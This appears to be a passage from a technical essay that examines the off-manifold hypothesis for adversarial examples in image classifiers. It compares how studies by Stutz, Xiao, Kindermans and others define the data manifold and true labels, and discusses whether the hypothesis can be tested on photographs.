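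Estimating the density is also difficult. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that if a sequence of continuous density models gets ever closer to the distribution of data on a thin set, the densities must grow without limit on or near that set and come arbitrarily close to zero elsewhere. Such a model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood while learning the wrong distribution along the manifold, and one cannot detect the mistake from the likelihood of test images. PixelCNN, the model behind PixelDefend, avoids this problem because it assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values.

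### What a generator adds and leaves out

Defining the manifold as a generator's outputs avoids the choice of a threshold, but those outputs may not match the support of the data. Suppose the data fill the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a decoder turns a code z into the point (z, z). The decoder reproduces every data point, but it also turns the code 3 into (3, 3), which is far outside the data. An attacker who searches over all codes could therefore find points that are on the manifold by the generator definition but off it by the support definition. Stutz and colleagues reduced this risk by setting limits on their codes.

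Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that an encoder and decoder can perfectly reconstruct some points outside the manifold. Tests that measure the distance between an image and its reconstruction can therefore fail to detect some off-manifold images.

The shape of the manifold causes further errors. A circle has one intrinsic dimension, but an encoder that uses one number has to cut the circle somewhere, so neighbouring points on either side of the cut get very different codes. A code of two numbers solves this, and in general 2k + 1 numbers are enough for any k-dimensional manifold. For k = 26 that is 53 numbers, but a decoder with 53 free inputs can produce a set with up to 53 dimensions instead of 26.

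Separate classes are harder to represent because a continuous generator with a connected set of codes must also produce images in the gaps between them. Jang and colleagues show that these images are not always extremely rare. They draw the codes from a mixture of Gaussian distributions and compare the high-density regions of the real and generated data, using the density threshold from their first theorem. If the mixture has fewer Gaussians than the data manifold has separate pieces, the two regions have different numbers of pieces. The generator then produces some point where the density of the generated data is above the threshold and the density of the real data is below it.

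This matters for defences that replace an input with the nearest generated image, because that image may lie in a gap where no real data occur. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or how large the gaps are. It also assumes that the classes are separate.

Latent-space attacks may be especially likely to find such gaps. An attack can change the pixels more for the same latent budget where a small change in the latent code causes a large change in the image, and images generated there tend to be off the manifold. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe a method that discards such images for this reason. Using one generator per class removes the gaps between classes, but not any gaps within a class.

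### Who decides the true label?

An altered image is adversarial only if it keeps its true label, and whether it does also depends on how that label is defined. In the dispute over Tsipras's toy dataset, Stutz and colleagues argue that shifting the normally distributed coordinate by 6 changes the true label under the data distribution.

Tsipras's full example has many weak coordinates, so small shifts across them can provide as much evidence as a single shift of 6 standard deviations. Suppose there are 100 weak coordinates, each with an average of 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Take an input whose weak coordinates are all at the average for its class, and shift each by 0.6 towards the other class. The weak coordinates now favour the other class by e^18, or about 66 million to 1, the same as after the single large shift. Each coordinate has moved only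 0.6 standard deviations, yet the label has changed under the data distribution. A person who ignored the weak coordinates would still see the original class.

Stutz's definition of the true label compares the probabilities of the labels at the altered image, but these probabilities do not exist where the data distribution has zero density. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this, apply the definition only to toy data and to altered inputs with positive density, and leave a more general one for future work. But their main finding is that pixel attacks on real networks produce images with zero density, so the rule they use against Tsipras's example can't determine the labels of those images. Instead, they have to assume that a small perturbation budget preserves what a person sees.

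Srinivas and colleagues face the same problem when they describe the most accurate possible classifier, whose answer is undefined off the manifold. They add noise to the data distribution so that every image has a positive density and therefore a most probable label. But they acknowledge that many such noisy distributions are possible, and the choice can change the label far from the data.

Human judgement is available both on and off the manifold, but it is less precise. Kindermans and Staats cite an ImageNet photograph that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. They also mention work by Tramèr and colleagues on the reverse attack, which changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. People had to judge whether those attacks succeeded.

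### Why studies reach opposite verdicts

Stutz and colleagues conclude that unconstrained attacks leave the manifold, while Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger. Both conclusions can be true because the two groups asked different questions. Stutz's group let the attacker go anywhere and measured where the altered images ended up, while Xiao's group confined the attacker and counted the errors. An unconstrained attacker may leave the manifold even if staying on it would also have worked.

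The two groups also used very different manifolds. The one for FONTS had six dimensions for each letter in each font, while Xiao's eigenspace attack on CIFAR-10 used at least 500 high-variance axes.

The dimension chosen for the tangent space can also change whether attacks count as more aligned with the manifold than a random direction. In the attacks that Yi's group measured on CIFAR-10, about 8% of the squared length lay along the estimated tangent space. A random direction has 4.2% of its squared length in a 128-dimensional tangent space, so the attacks are more aligned with the manifold than chance predicts. In a 300-dimensional tangent space the random share is 9.8%, so the same 8% would make them less aligned than chance predicts.

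Xiao's paper lists the concentric spheres experiment by Gilmer's group as support for the off-manifold view, while Stutz's paper lists the same experiment as evidence of on-manifold adversarial examples. Stutz's reading is better because the attack returned every point to its sphere after each step.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) approximate the manifold with the set of an autoencoder's outputs. They propose that training pulls the decision boundary close to this manifold, with shallow dimples around the training images.

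### Can anyone test the hypothesis on photographs?

A sceptic can object that the off-manifold hypothesis is untestable on natural images. Kindermans and Staats, who support it, concede much of this. They call it "incredibly hard" to decide whether a given photograph is on the manifold, because different lenses distort images differently and compression adds artefacts. Nobody knows the full process that produces photographs, so nobody can rule out that it could produce a particular altered one.

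The more serious worry is that supporters of the hypothesis can blame any failed prediction on a poorly learned manifold. If attacks work by leaving the manifold, projecting images back onto it should stop them, yet attackers defeated Defense-GAN and PixelDefend. Kindermans and Staats respond that the idea was sound but the learned manifolds were poor. Similarly, Stutz's group attributed a weaker result on Fashion-MNIST to their generators. Both explanations are plausible, but they are convincing only if better generators then produce the predicted result.

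One reply is to use synthetic data, such as drawn curves or transformed letters, because the experimenter then knows which images the generating process can produce and can predict the outcome. Kindermans and Staats made such a prediction when they expanded the training distribution to include the attacked curves, and most of the attacks stopped working. This shows that the hypothesis can be tested, but not that it holds for photographs. They note that training with noise had helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they expect a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still have adversarial examples.

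The other reply is to measure how much of an effect points along the manifold, rather than classify it as on or off. Srinivas and colleagues compare a network's response to off-manifold noise with its response to noise in all directions. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) measures the fraction of a network's gradient that lies in the tangent space and compares it with the fraction expected for a random vector. It also tracks this fraction during training and finds that retraining from a different random seed changes it only slightly. Haldar's ratio of low to high variance is also a graded measure.

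Predictions based on these measures can fail when tested on photographs, since a gradient may be no more aligned with the manifold than a random vector. The measures still depend on how the manifold is defined, because they need an estimate of the tangent space or a division between high and low variance. But an experimenter can repeat the measurement with tangent spaces of, say, 26, 128 and 300 dimensions, and from more than one generator. If attacks were more aligned with normal directions than random vectors were in every case, the choice of manifold would be unlikely to explain the result.
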